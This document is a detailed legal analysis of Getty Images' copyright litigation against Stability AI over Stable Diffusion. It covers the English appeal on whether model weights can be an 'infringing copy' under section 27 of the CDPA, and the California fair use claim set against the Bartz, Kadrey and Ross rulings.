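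Lane's argument about companies copying abroad did not persuade her. She said that the CDPA protects owners against copying, and that Parliament could not have intended a model that is not an infringing copy to fall within the definition of one. This answer is rather circular, because the parties disagreed about whether the model falls within that definition. Her ruling leaves companies free to train a model abroad in a way that would infringe in the UK and then import it, provided that it contains none of the originals.

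### A pirated CD, a memory chip and the weights

The parties argued at length over analogies, most of them Stability's. The judge found them "invariably controversial" and put them aside, but comparing the weights with the pirated CD and Sony's chip makes her ruling easier to follow.

| Article | The copying involved | Has it contained the work? | Infringing copy on the judge's reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
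| Pirated CD pressed abroad | Pressing the disc copies the album | Yes, and it still does | Yes, once someone imports it or proposes to |
| RAM chip in a UK console during play | The console copies the game into the chip | Yes, for a fraction of a second | Yes, for that fraction of a second |
| The same chip afterwards | The same | Yes, but it no longer does | No |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | Training requires copies of the photographs on other equipment | No | No |

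The closest match to Sony's chip is the memory of the graphics chips used for training, which held Getty's photographs for a time. That memory would presumably have been an infringing copy in the UK while it held them. But the chips were in data centres abroad, like the consoles of Ball's foreign customers, and Getty was not complaining about anyone importing them.

### Downloads, web access and knowledge

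The claim had already failed, but the trial judge made findings of fact in case a higher court disagreed with her about the law. She found that Stability had made the weights for version 2 and several versions of XL available on Hugging Face. One of Stability's witnesses agreed that there would have been many downloads in the UK, and she thought the number might run into millions. Since an article can be intangible, each download was an import.

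The judge did not have to decide whether Stability or the user was the importer. Section 27(3) requires only that somebody has imported the article, and Stability could then be liable under section 23 for distributing it. She found that Stability had distributed version 2, XL and version 1.6 in the course of business. Including version 1.6 may be a mistake, because it is not in her list of the weights available for download.

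DreamStudio was different because the weights stay on servers abroad. Getty accepted that using it does not involve importing or transferring the model. The judge held that the claim over DreamStudio would fail even if she was wrong about the meaning of "infringing copy". She held the same for the Developer Platform, through which programmers connect their own software to Stability's models. Popple and Acton think web access might let Stability get round the law if Getty wins its appeal.

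Getty also had to show that it owned the photographs or held them under an exclusive licence, and it succeeded only in part. It failed to prove that it owned two pictures of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground, which Mark Kolbe took in November 2015. Getty said that its Australian sales company employed him at the time, and produced personnel records showing that he had worked there since 1998, but the company did not exist until 2006. The judge also held that only seven of the 14 sample licences chosen by the parties were exclusive. Getty probably cannot sue over photographs that it holds only on terms like those of the other seven.

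Stability's written defence on knowledge was that it did not know or believe that the model reproduced any of its training images. That would not help if Getty's reading of section 27 were correct, because on that reading the model doesn't have to reproduce anything to be an infringing copy. Stability's knowledge of the training would matter instead. The judge found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that works like Getty's were protected by copyright, that the training data had come from the internet without the owners' consent, and that the data included pictures with Getty's watermark.

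Stability called no witness on this issue, so much of the evidence came from its internal messages. In June 2022, two months before the public release, Mostaque and others discussed removing watermarks from the dataset. They expected people to object that the model had used their copyrighted work without payment. One message read "there is going to be a ton of noise over it", whether or not the company turned out to be legally in the clear. In February 2023, Joe Penna of Stability wrote in an email that every model then in development was "not releasable" because of problems that included copying logos and copyrighted artworks. By then Stability also had Getty's letter of claim, dated 16 January 2023.

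After the trial, the parties gave the judge an agreed chart showing how the issues fitted together, which indicated that Stability would admit knowledge if the court accepted Getty's interpretation of the CDPA. She had gone through the evidence on knowledge because she had not understood this to be Stability's position during the trial. If the Court of Appeal adopts Getty's interpretation, Stability is therefore unlikely to escape liability by denying knowledge.

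## Getty's appeal: the grounds, the answers and the possible results

At the hearing in the week of 9 November 2026, Getty has to persuade the Court of Appeal that Stable Diffusion's weights can be an infringing copy of its photographs even though they have never contained one. It must show both that an article can be an infringing copy without being a copy, and that "making" the weights includes training them, when the copying happened, and not only saving the final file. Joanna Smith decided both points against Getty. Stability can also argue again that an "article" has to be a physical object, a point it lost before her.

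Getty must succeed on all of these to win the appeal, so it will probably lose, although lawyers who have written about the case consider the law arguable either way. Popple and Acton say the Court of Appeal tends to give judgment one or two months after a hearing, so the decision could come in December 2026 or January 2027.

### Permission to appeal

The losing side in an English civil trial needs permission to appeal. A judge can grant it if the appeal has a real prospect of success, or if there is another compelling reason to hear it. A prospect is "real" if it is more than fanciful, so a respectable argument about the meaning of a statute is often enough.

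Fairhurst (2026) notes in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* that both sides asked for permission to appeal on the points they had lost. In her High Court ruling of 16 December 2025, Joanna Smith held that Getty's copyright appeal met both tests for permission because it raised a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and the answer could affect software and other intangible articles as well as AI models. She refused Stability's request on trade marks, partly because it was really a challenge to her findings of fact.

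The Court of Appeal rarely overturns a trial judge's findings of fact, because the trial judge heard the witnesses. But it decides for itself what an Act of Parliament means, so it can replace Joanna Smith's reading of section 27 if it disagrees with her.

The judge let Getty argue all its grounds. She said that she didn't necessarily accept that every ground had a real prospect of success, but she saw no reason to "salami-slice" them. Her permission is therefore not much of a guide to the result of the appeal.

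The appeal will not decide whether the weights store any photographs, because Getty did not argue at trial that they do. Slaughter and May think it is probably too late to raise that argument now, and Getty does not appear to be trying.

### The wording of section 27

Popple and Acton list eight complaints that Getty makes about the judgment, three of them about the text of the CDPA. Getty says the judge ignored a clear definition of "infringing copy" in section 27 and added a requirement that the article be a copy. It also says she should not have relied on section 17, which explains what copying is, to decide what an infringing copy is.

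The definition does not mention what the article contains. Parliament often defines a term more broadly than its ordinary meaning, and courts normally follow the definition.

Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) argues that the court probably got this wrong, based on the word "also" in section 27(3). It treats what follows that word as a full alternative definition, which an article can meet even if it never contained the work. The word seems too little to support that reading. It shows that Parliament was adding imported articles to those already covered by section 27(2), but the test in both subsections is whether making the article infringed, or would have. "Also" doesn't show whether both subsections assume that the article is a copy.

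Translations give Getty a better argument. Suppose a publisher abroad prints an unauthorised French translation of an English novel and ships the books to London. Translating a novel is adaptation, a restricted act separate from copying. The books surely should count as infringing copies, though hardly a sentence in them appears in the original. So "copy" in section 27 may have a broader meaning than the judge allowed. But a translation keeps the author's characters, scenes and dialogue, and the weights contain nothing comparable from Getty's photographs.

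Stability has a good reply based on the Act's wording. The meanings that section 17 gives to "copying and copies" apply throughout the part of the Act that deals with copyright, which includes section 27. Getty can answer, as it did at trial, that section 27 defines its own term.

These textual complaints are the strongest part of Getty's appeal. The judge added a condition to section 27 that Parliament did not write, and the Court of Appeal may well be uncomfortable with that. However, the pirated disc, the translated novel and Sony's memory chip all contain something of the work, at least for a moment. This counts against Getty, which is asking the court to recognise the first infringing copy that never contained anything of the work.

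### What "making" includes

Even if an infringing copy does not have to be a copy, Getty still has to show that copying the photographs was part of making the weights. Getty says that the judge looked only at the finished model and ignored how it was developed. It calls her reasoning circular because she held that section 27 does not cover a process that infringes copyright but produces something that isn't an infringing copy, when the dispute is about whether the model is an infringing copy. It also disputes her view that making the weights means recording their values rather than working them out.

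The complaint about development looks weak, because the judge had plainly considered the training and thought it made no legal difference. In the paragraph that Getty criticises, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), she called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt during training. Getty is right about the circular reasoning, but the sentence only restates a conclusion she had reached for other reasons, so removing it would change little.

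Getty has a stronger point about recording. The weights are numbers recorded in the computer's memory throughout training, and the software overwrites them after each batch of pictures. Saving the file at the end copies numbers that already exist, so it is odd to count only that step as making the weights.

Carpmaels & Ransford compare making the model's weights to baking a cake, which includes choosing, buying and mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven. In this comparison, the photographs are the ingredients of the weights, even though nobody can get them back out.

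Stability can argue that making the model involved infringement but was not itself an infringement, even if the model could not exist without the copying. Section 27(3) applies only if making the article in the UK would have "constituted" an infringement. Getty would answer that the copying continues throughout the making of the model, because the training software keeps loading photographs into memory until it makes the last change to the weights. That is a fair answer, and it makes this argument closer than it first looks.

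The greater difficulty with Getty's reading is its breadth. The Mondaq commentary calls it a "but for" argument, meaning that Stability could not have made the model without the photographs. Popple and Acton warn that, on such a reading, an article might infringe if its maker benefited from an infringing work at any stage.

A games studio abroad might have artists who use pirated drawing software. Running the software copies it into the computer's memory, which needs the owner's permission under UK law, and the artists could not have drawn their game without running it. On a "but for" test, every copy of the game that reaches the UK would be an infringing copy of the drawing software, even though the game contains none of that software. A British shop that heard about the piracy and kept selling the game would be liable.

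Getty could try to narrow its case by arguing that the photographs are the material from which the software calculates the weights, while the drawing software is only a tool. That distinction seems sensible, but the court would have to read it into the word "making". This would be awkward for Getty to request, because it criticises the trial judge for reading things into section 27.

### The pensions case and the memory chip

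Getty also says that the judge misapplied *G4S*, the pensions case, and *Sony v Ball*, the case about the PlayStation chip. Both are High Court decisions, which the Court of Appeal can decline to follow, so Getty would gain only a little by showing that the judge misread them.

Getty's complaint about *G4S* has some force, because Mrs Justice Joanna Smith took the reasoning further than the pensions judge had. *Sony v Ball* probably won't decide the appeal, because either side can use it. The Court of Appeal can quote Mr Justice Laddie's words about how an article is made if it agrees with Getty, or point out that the chip in that case did hold game data if it doesn't.

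### Training abroad and selling in the UK

Finally, Getty argues that the judge did not take proper account of the purpose of section 27. Carpmaels & Ransford describe the rule on imports as a safeguard against people who infringe abroad and then bring the results into the UK. Getty says Stability did this.

The same question arises for most generative models, since developers tend to train them outside the UK and bring them to the UK market only when they are ready, as Slaughter and May point out. The judge's reading is also unfair to British developers, and it sends work abroad without helping photographers. The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, covers only non-commercial research, Slaughter and May explain. A company that trains a commercial model in Manchester without licences therefore risks a lawsuit in the UK, while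 a competitor can train the same model in Virginia and sell it in Manchester without that risk.

Stability's best reply is that this is a matter for Parliament. The 1988 Act gives owners a remedy against imported copies, and a court can't extend that remedy to other things just because the result would be fairer.

The European Union dealt with the problem through legislation. Under its AI Act, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the models. The aim is to stop companies gaining an advantage there by training in places with lower copyright standards. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This scheme is quite different from treating the model as pirated goods, and a court has no power to create one like it.

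The British government consulted on AI and copyright until 25 February 2025 and received more than 11,500 responses. Campaigners for copyright owners then tried to add transparency rules to a data bill, which became law on 19 June 2025 without those rules. Stability can argue that Parliament is clearly aware of the subject and should be left to deal with it. Getty can argue that Parliament's choice not to act in 2025 doesn't change the meaning of the Act it passed in 1988, and that if section 27 of that Act already covers the weights, the court doesn't need to extend the law.

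The risk of retrospective liability strengthens Stability's reply. A new statute usually applies only to conduct after it comes into force, but a judgment on what an existing statute means also applies to the past, and copyright owners generally have six years to sue. A win for Getty could therefore make companies liable for models they distributed in the UK years ago, if they knew enough about the training. Popple and Acton describe the Court of Appeal as fairly friendly to intellectual property owners and willing to make big decisions, but expect it to consider such consequences.

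The policy argument is a good reason to choose Getty's reading only if the wording allows both readings.

### Does an article have to be physical?

Stability won the copyright claim, so it does not need permission to defend that result for a reason the judge rejected. It can raise the reason in a respondent's notice, the document in which the winner of a trial gives other grounds for upholding the decision. Popple and Acton expected Stability to use this notice to argue that an article must be tangible, and the Mondaq commentary includes the same prediction.

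The commentary makes a good case that only an electrical transmission travels from a server abroad to the UK, and that the CDPA has a separate rule for transmissions. Sending a work to the public electronically is a form of primary infringement called communication to the public, and the sender can be liable without knowing that it infringes. On this view, Joanna Smith mixed Parliament's rules for goods with its rules for transmissions.

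People who sell pirated downloads are already liable for communicating the works to the public, so the copyright owner can stop the sales even if the rules on secondary infringement don't apply. This weakens one of the better reasons for the judge's decision, that these sellers would otherwise escape those rules.

Getty could not easily switch to that claim, because the weights contain no photograph to communicate. Arguing that the article is the disk on which someone in the UK saves the weights would not help much more. A disk is physical and, as with Sony's chip, an existing device can become an infringing copy when data reaches it. But the relevant act of making would then be the download, which happens in the UK and copies only a file of numbers, so the training abroad would no longer be relevant.

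Joanna Smith's answer, that courts should apply an old statute to new technology where the statute's purpose allows, is respectable. But Popple and Acton think the Court of Appeal could quite possibly overrule her, particularly if it is willing to consult the parliamentary debates on the 1988 Act, as she was not. They add that further thought makes it seem more likely that Parliament meant primary infringement to deal with intangible things.

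### If the appeal fails

The Court of Appeal could dismiss the appeal for the reason Joanna Smith gave, that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Companies could then distribute a model in the UK without liability for secondary infringement if the model had never contained the copyright owner's work. High Court judges would have to follow the ruling in later cases.

A copyright owner who could prove that a model had memorised their work would still have a chance. On 11 November 2025, a week after the English judgment, a court in Munich upheld claims against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. According to Carpmaels & Ransford, the court found that training data can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable. An owner with similar evidence could argue in an English court that the weights are a copy of the work in the ordinary sense, without relying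 on Getty's reading of section 27.

The court might instead accept Getty's reading of "infringing copy" but agree with the judge that making the weights means recording them, in which case Getty would still lose. The next claimant would have to show that recording the weights reproduced its work, which again means proving memorisation.

If the court held that an article must be physical, the effect would be much wider. Nobody could claim secondary infringement over the import of an AI model, a computer game or an album by download, and proof of memorisation would make no difference. The owner of a memorised photograph would instead have to argue that putting the weights online communicates the photograph to the public. That would be easier in one respect, because the owner would not have to prove what the company knew. The ruling would also produce strange results, such as treating the weights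 as an imported article if someone carried them through Heathrow on a memory stick but not if they downloaded the same file at home.

If the judges agree with Joanna Smith about the word "copy", they do not have to decide whether a download counts as an "article". Her view that it does would then stand, but only as a High Court decision, which another High Court judge could depart from.

### If Getty wins

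Slaughter and May point out that if the court adopts Getty's reading of section 27, it would still have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. That could bring an English court close to ruling on whether AI training is lawful, a question left undecided when Getty withdrew its training claim.

Stability would probably look for an exception. One allows certain temporary copies, and according to the Mondaq commentary, the High Court never had to decide whether it applies. It might cover the brief copies in the memory of the graphics chips, but it fits poorly with the photographs Stability stored on Amazon's servers before training on them. The exception for text and data mining looks no more promising, because Stability was running a business. It might have been more relevant to the first versions of the model, which the CompVis researchers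 trained, but the judge did not find that Stability had distributed those.

Getty has already dealt with most of the other requirements, but it could claim only for photographs that it owns or holds under an exclusive licence. The Court of Appeal could decide the remaining points itself or send them back to the High Court.

A win for Getty would probably cover downloads but not web access, as Joanna Smith held. Popple and Acton leave open that Getty might find an argument against this, but it is hard to see what it would be when the weights stay on a server abroad. Stability could therefore stop offering downloads in the UK and provide the model only online, which is the more common way to use it, according to the Mondaq commentary.

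Developers that publish their weights would have the most to lose. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers outside the UK could carry on much as before. If it put the weights on a server in London to give British customers faster service, it would presumably be importing them.

If Getty won, British companies that had downloaded a model could also be liable, because possessing an infringing copy in the course of business can be secondary infringement if the company knows or has reason to believe that the copy infringes. Many companies could say that they had no reason to suspect the weights before the Court of Appeal ruled, but few could say so after a widely reported judgment, especially if Getty had written to them. An advertising agency that runs Stable Diffusion on its own computers might have to delete it or ask for a licence, even though it had no part in the training.

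### A further appeal

Either side could ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court and, if refused, could ask the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court takes only cases that raise an arguable point of law of general public importance and that it thinks it ought to hear at that time. The meaning of "infringing copy" would be a strong candidate because it affects almost every company that brings a foreign-trained model into the UK.

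The process could easily take another year or more. Until the Supreme Court ruled, High Court judges would have to follow the Court of Appeal, so if Getty had won there, other copyright owners could start their own claims without waiting. Parliament could also amend section 27 in the meantime, but an amendment would probably apply only to future imports, so the courts would still have to decide Getty's claim over the earlier ones.

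## The copyright claim in California: copying and fair use

In California, Getty is suing over the copying itself, the kind of claim it had to drop in London. The first of the seven counts in its complaint is direct copyright infringement. Getty can probably prove that somebody copied many of its photographs onto American computers, so the count is likely to depend on fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts have ruled both ways on whether fair use covers AI training, and none of those rulings binds Trina L. Thompson, the judge in Getty's case.

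### What Getty has to prove

For each photograph, Getty has to show that it owns the copyright or holds an exclusive licence, that the photograph has a US copyright registration, and that Stability copied it. It doesn't have to show that Stability knew about the copyright.

Ownership was a problem in London, where only half of the sample licences turned out to be exclusive. In California, Getty could choose which photographs to rely on, and it says in its complaint that it owns or exclusively licenses all 25,647 on its list. Stability intends to make Getty prove this. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions Thompson has to follow, takes an approach similar to the English one. In *Minden Pictures v. John Wiley & Sons* (2015), it let a picture agency sue although the photographers had kept some rights. Two years later, in *DRK Photo v. McGraw-Hill*, it did not let an agency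 sue because its agreements with photographers were not exclusive.

Registration should be easier to prove, because Getty has listed a registration number for every picture. Agencies often register thousands of photographs at once, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Alaska Stock v. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt* (2014) that such a registration can cover each photograph as well as the collection. Getty also registered its whole database on 29 November 2022, and its copyright claim covers the titles and captions as well as the pictures. The captions are a weaker part of the claim, because copyright doesn't protect facts. One caption, for example, describes Lake Oroville in California during a drought and gives the date and the water level.

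To prove copying, Getty starts from LAION's lists of links, which it says include a link to each of the 25,647 photographs. A link doesn't prove that anyone downloaded the photograph, so Getty needs Stability's records, which it asked for in November 2025. It has warned the court that it may also need evidence from developers in the UK and Germany. The parties will probably dispute how many photographs were copied, and whether Stability or the CompVis researchers did the copying for the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

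### Training and outputs

Getty makes two accusations in its copyright claim. It set them out in Getty Images and Stability AI's *Joint Case Management Statement and Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), in which both sides describe the case to the judge.

One of Getty's claims is that Stability copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models. Getty alleges several copies of each: the downloaded picture, a smaller encoded version, and further versions with noise added. It says Stability stored the encoded copies rather than holding them only momentarily. If this copying was infringement, it was complete before anyone generated an image, whether or not the finished model contains any of the photographs.

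The other accusation is that Stable Diffusion generates pictures "substantially similar to, or derivatives of" Getty's works. To decide this, a court would have to compare each generated picture with a particular photograph. Getty's complaint includes one such pair and cites two studies of memorisation. In one of them, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from the caption of each, and found only about a hundred near-copies. So the model can reproduce training pictures but rarely does, and the study gives no reason to think that many of the near-copies are of Getty's photographs.

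Adding the word "derivatives" does not help Getty much, because the Ninth Circuit has held since the 1980s that a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original. That requirement applies even if the word could mean that every picture the model generates derives from the training photographs.

Stability has already made its likely arguments in a different lawsuit. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued Stability and others in Los Angeles in July 2026 over about 104,000 pictures. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability argues that EVOX is trying to protect a "look" of white backgrounds, lighting and camera height, which copyright does not cover. It also argues that users, not Stability, generate the pictures. Getty can reply that DreamStudio runs on Stability's machines, and Getty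 alleges that Stability keeps copies of what DreamStudio produces. Getty would have more difficulty answering this argument when people download the model and run it on their own computers.

Getty's accusation about training is much stronger than its accusation about outputs. Getty dropped its outputs claim in the London case, and Stability has asked Getty to identify the specific outputs that it says infringe.

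Thompson did not test either accusation in her ruling of 23 April 2026, because Stability had asked her to dismiss only counts two to seven, which concern watermarks, trade marks and unfair competition. Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026) nevertheless listed copyright infringement among the claims she found sufficient. Stability accepted that direct infringement was the main legal issue and said it had several defences, "chief among them" fair use.

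### How fair use works

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the defendant used;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Stability has to prove fair use. A court weighs the factors together, and the first and last usually matter most. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a different purpose from the original. A jury can settle disputed facts, but since *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the judge decides whether those facts amount to fair use.

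Courts usually want evidence before they decide fair use. Mondaq's *Courts Are Not Short Circuiting AI Copyright Claims at the Pleading Stage* gives the example of a New York judge who denied Bloomberg's motion to dismiss a suit by authors on fair use grounds. Stability did not seek dismissal on those grounds against Getty, but it is doing so against EVOX, with a hearing planned for 11 January 2027. A win there would help Stability but would not bind Thompson.

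Stability also argues that EVOX sued too late. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and Stability says the public has known about the model and its training data since October 2022. By that measure, Getty sued in time, because it filed in California on 14 August 2025, eight days before the third anniversary of Stable Diffusion's release. The three-year limit may be one reason Getty stopped waiting for the Delaware court.

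### Three rulings on AI training

Two judges in the same district as Getty's case ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* two days apart in June 2025. In both cases, authors had sued over the use of their books to train a language model.

Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from the storage of the pirated copies. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that its model gave users copies of their books. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and called it transformative, "spectacularly so", but he held that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed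 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, so the Ninth Circuit did not review the ruling.

Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training its Llama models was highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he therefore required the thirteen authors to win decisively on market harm, but they had no real evidence of it. Llama would not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta but made clear that the record was poor and that developers would often lose to owners with better evidence.

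The third ruling, by contrast, rejected a fair use defence. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. A contractor working for ROSS turned thousands of these into questions and paired each question with passages from judgments, producing about 25,000 memos for training the search engine. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, an opinion written by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and dated 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeal court held that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

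The Third Circuit's ruling for Thomson Reuters against ROSS was the first American appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. ROSS argued that its customers never saw a headnote, only passages from public judgments. The court thought this made little difference. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build another tool for the same purpose. The court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", as quoted in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026).

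The Third Circuit's decision binds federal courts in Delaware, where Getty first sued. Getty left that court thirteen months before the ruling, so in California it can cite the decision only as persuasive authority.

| Ruling | What resembles Getty's case | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | A generative model; copying of whole creative works | The authors alleged no infringing outputs; Anthropic had bought some of the books |
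| *Kadrey* | A generative model; copying without payment; a claim for lost licence fees | The books came from pirate sites; the authors had no real evidence of market harm |
| *Ross* | A rival selling to the same customers; an owner that uses its own material for AI | The system generated nothing new; the headnotes were mostly factual; free judgments could have done the same job |

The two judges who ruled on generative models found for the developers on training, and the court that ruled against a developer noted that its system was not generative. These rulings give Stability good reason to be hopeful. But both cases on generative models concerned books, and neither judge had evidence like Getty's, from a company that sells pictures and training data and has its own image generator.

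Reactions to the *Ross* decision were predictably divided. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

### The purpose of training

Stability says its purpose is for the models to learn statistical patterns linking words, concepts and visual features. It told Thompson that the result is "a transformative tool for human creativity, not a database of copies". Getty says Stability copied its pictures to compete with it "in the market for commercial imagery and generative AI content".

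Both descriptions can be true, so the difficulty is deciding which one counts as the use. Training looks very different from anything customers do with Getty's photographs, because they don't license them to adjust a model's weights. But if the use is the whole business, which takes in photographs and produces pictures for customers who want them, it looks a lot like Getty's.

Alsup and Chhabria looked mainly at the training. So did the US government in the statement it filed on 1 September 2026 in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reports the government's view that courts must analyse training and outputs as separate uses. Sag (2026) largely agrees in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. But the government was writing about language models trained on text, and Thompson does not have to adopt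 its view.

The Third Circuit considered the purpose of the training, and Getty will presumably ask Thompson to do the same. Getty can rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph Lynn Goldsmith took in 1981, and after Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of the portraits to a magazine. The court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, because her photograph and the portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. A generated picture that illustrates an article in place of a Getty photograph arguably serves the same purpose as the photograph.

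In Warhol v. Goldsmith, the Andy Warhol Foundation had licensed a picture in which Goldsmith's photograph was plainly recognisable, but most of what Stable Diffusion generates resembles no particular photograph. The decision requires courts to examine each use separately, which is why the government cites it in support of the developers.

Stability can also cite two older Ninth Circuit decisions about photographs, which do bind Thompson. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003) and *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), search engines had copied whole photographs from the web to make thumbnails for their results. The court held that this was fair use because the thumbnails helped people find pictures and did not replace the originals. Stability can argue that it also copied pictures from the open web for a technical purpose. Getty can answer that thumbnails led people to the photographer's website, whereas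 Stable Diffusion gives them a reason not to go there. The Third Circuit drew much the same distinction between ROSS and Google Books, which lets people search the text of books and could lead them to buy copies.

ROSS had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw. If Stability's marketing or internal messages similarly present its models as a cheaper source of stock photographs, Getty's description of the purpose becomes much more convincing. Getty has asked for the marketing material. Stability's description becomes much more convincing if most users make fantasy art or designs for games. The use is certainly commercial, since subscriptions to Stability's services cost between $9 and $99 a month when Getty filed its complaint, but Alsup and Chhabria both found fair use by plainly commercial companies.

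Getty also stresses that its websites' terms forbid copying by automated tools. The Third Circuit counted similar conduct against ROSS, whose staff had tried to get into Westlaw by using other people's accounts or hiding whom they worked for, though the court doubted how much good faith matters in fair use. Stability's conduct seems less bad, because the pictures were on public web pages and nobody had to pretend to be a customer to download them. But they were watermarked previews of pictures that Getty sells, and Stability had not paid for them. That puts the pictures somewhere between the books Anthropic bought and the ones it pirated.

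### Photographs, and copying all of them

The second factor favours owners whose work is creative and unpublished. Getty calls its pictures original and creative, and courts readily accept that photographs involve creative choices about light, angle and timing. But Getty had already published these pictures online, which helps Stability a little. In *Kelly*, the Ninth Circuit weighed both points and found that the factor slightly favoured the photographer.

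The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, depends largely on which photographs are on Getty's list. A staged picture of a man playing the drums in silhouette counts as more creative than a news picture of a rescued sea lion. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both held that this factor favoured the authors who had sued AI companies, but gave it little weight.

The amount used initially favors Getty because, as it says, Stability copied the works of Getty's photographers "in their entirety" for training. But the Ninth Circuit has held that copying a whole photograph can be reasonable if the purpose requires it, and it treated this factor as neutral in the search engine cases. A model also needs to be trained on whole pictures, because it can't learn much about what a picture shows from only part of it.

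The two *Ross* rulings took different approaches to this factor. Stephanos Bibas, the judge whose decision ROSS appealed, looked at how much of the work reached the public. FKKS's *Court Rules That Developers Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* reports that he found this favoured ROSS, which never showed its customers a headnote. That approach would also favour Stability, because users seldom see anything close to a Getty photograph.

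The Third Circuit considered whether ROSS had taken more than it needed. ROSS pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. This did not persuade the court, which said, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS could have written its training questions from ten million judgments that anyone may copy.

On this approach, Getty's own image generator is relevant. Getty says the generator, which it now offers with the AI company Bria, was trained only on licensed material. If that is right, a developer can make an image generator without copying photographs it has no permission to use. Stability could reply that a model trained on a smaller collection is less capable, and that no library of licensed pictures was large enough for what it wanted to build. Experts could test this by comparing the two models. Stability has already asked for evidence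 about how Getty developed and trained its generator.

### Lost sales of photographs

Generated pictures can take customers from Getty even if they don't copy any particular photograph. Someone who needs a picture of a meeting for a company brochure can type a description into DreamStudio without visiting Getty's website. Lawyers call this market dilution, and whether it counts under the fourth fair use factor may be the most important unsettled question in the case.

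Alsup thought that it didn't. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria strongly disagreed, because no child can produce an endless stream of books in hours. He thought dilution could often defeat a fair use defence, even when the training was highly transformative, but the plaintiffs in his case had barely raised the argument. The US government has since called the theory "deeply flawed", arguing that copyright does not protect an owner from new works in the same genre.

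Chhabria's approach fits the statute better. Section 107 refers to the effect of the *use* on the market, and flooding a market with substitutes is an effect of training a model on the works in it. The objection is still serious, because copyright has never entitled anyone to a market free of competing pictures, and a photographer owes Getty nothing for studying its website and then taking better photographs.

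If dilution counts, stock photography is a good place to look for it. Buyers of novels usually care who wrote them, but buyers of a picture of a handshake mostly don't care who took it and could use a generated one instead. An editor who wants a record of a flood, however, needs a photograph of that flood. Getty sells both kinds of picture, and its more generic stock photographs probably give it a better case than the news pictures it is famous for.

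Getty's complaint contains little evidence of lost sales. It cites Reddit users who say they have stopped buying stock photographs, and a 2024 estimate that people had made more than 12.5 billion images with Stable Diffusion models. The estimate doesn't show how many of those images replaced a sale. Getty would do better to show its revenue for different kinds of picture before and after August 2022, and to present customers who can explain why they left. In *Ross*, some law firms had switched from Westlaw to its competitor. Stability has asked for Getty's evidence of lost sales.

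Even if sales clearly fell, the two sides could dispute the cause. The existence of other companies' image generators, some more popular than Stability's, may not matter much, because courts consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A better argument for Stability is that customers would have left even if every model had been trained only on licensed pictures. Getty's own generator supports this argument, since it also produces pictures that customers can use in place of photographs.

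### Lost licences and Getty's own generator

Getty says that Stability has also harmed the market for training data, by taking for nothing what other technology companies pay Getty for.

Counting lost licence fees as harm involves a circularity, because every defendant who claims fair use has failed to pay for a licence. If the missing fee always counted, the fourth factor would always favour the owner. Courts therefore count lost licence fees only in markets that already exist or are likely to develop, and some won't count them at all if the use is transformative. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of harm, holding that authors have no right to a market for licensing their books as training material.

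Bibas took the opposite view in *Ross*, where FKKS report that he found harm to a potential market for AI training data as well as to Westlaw itself. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit decided the market-harm factor for Thomson Reuters on appeal because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The appeal decision therefore helps Getty more on competition than on licensing.

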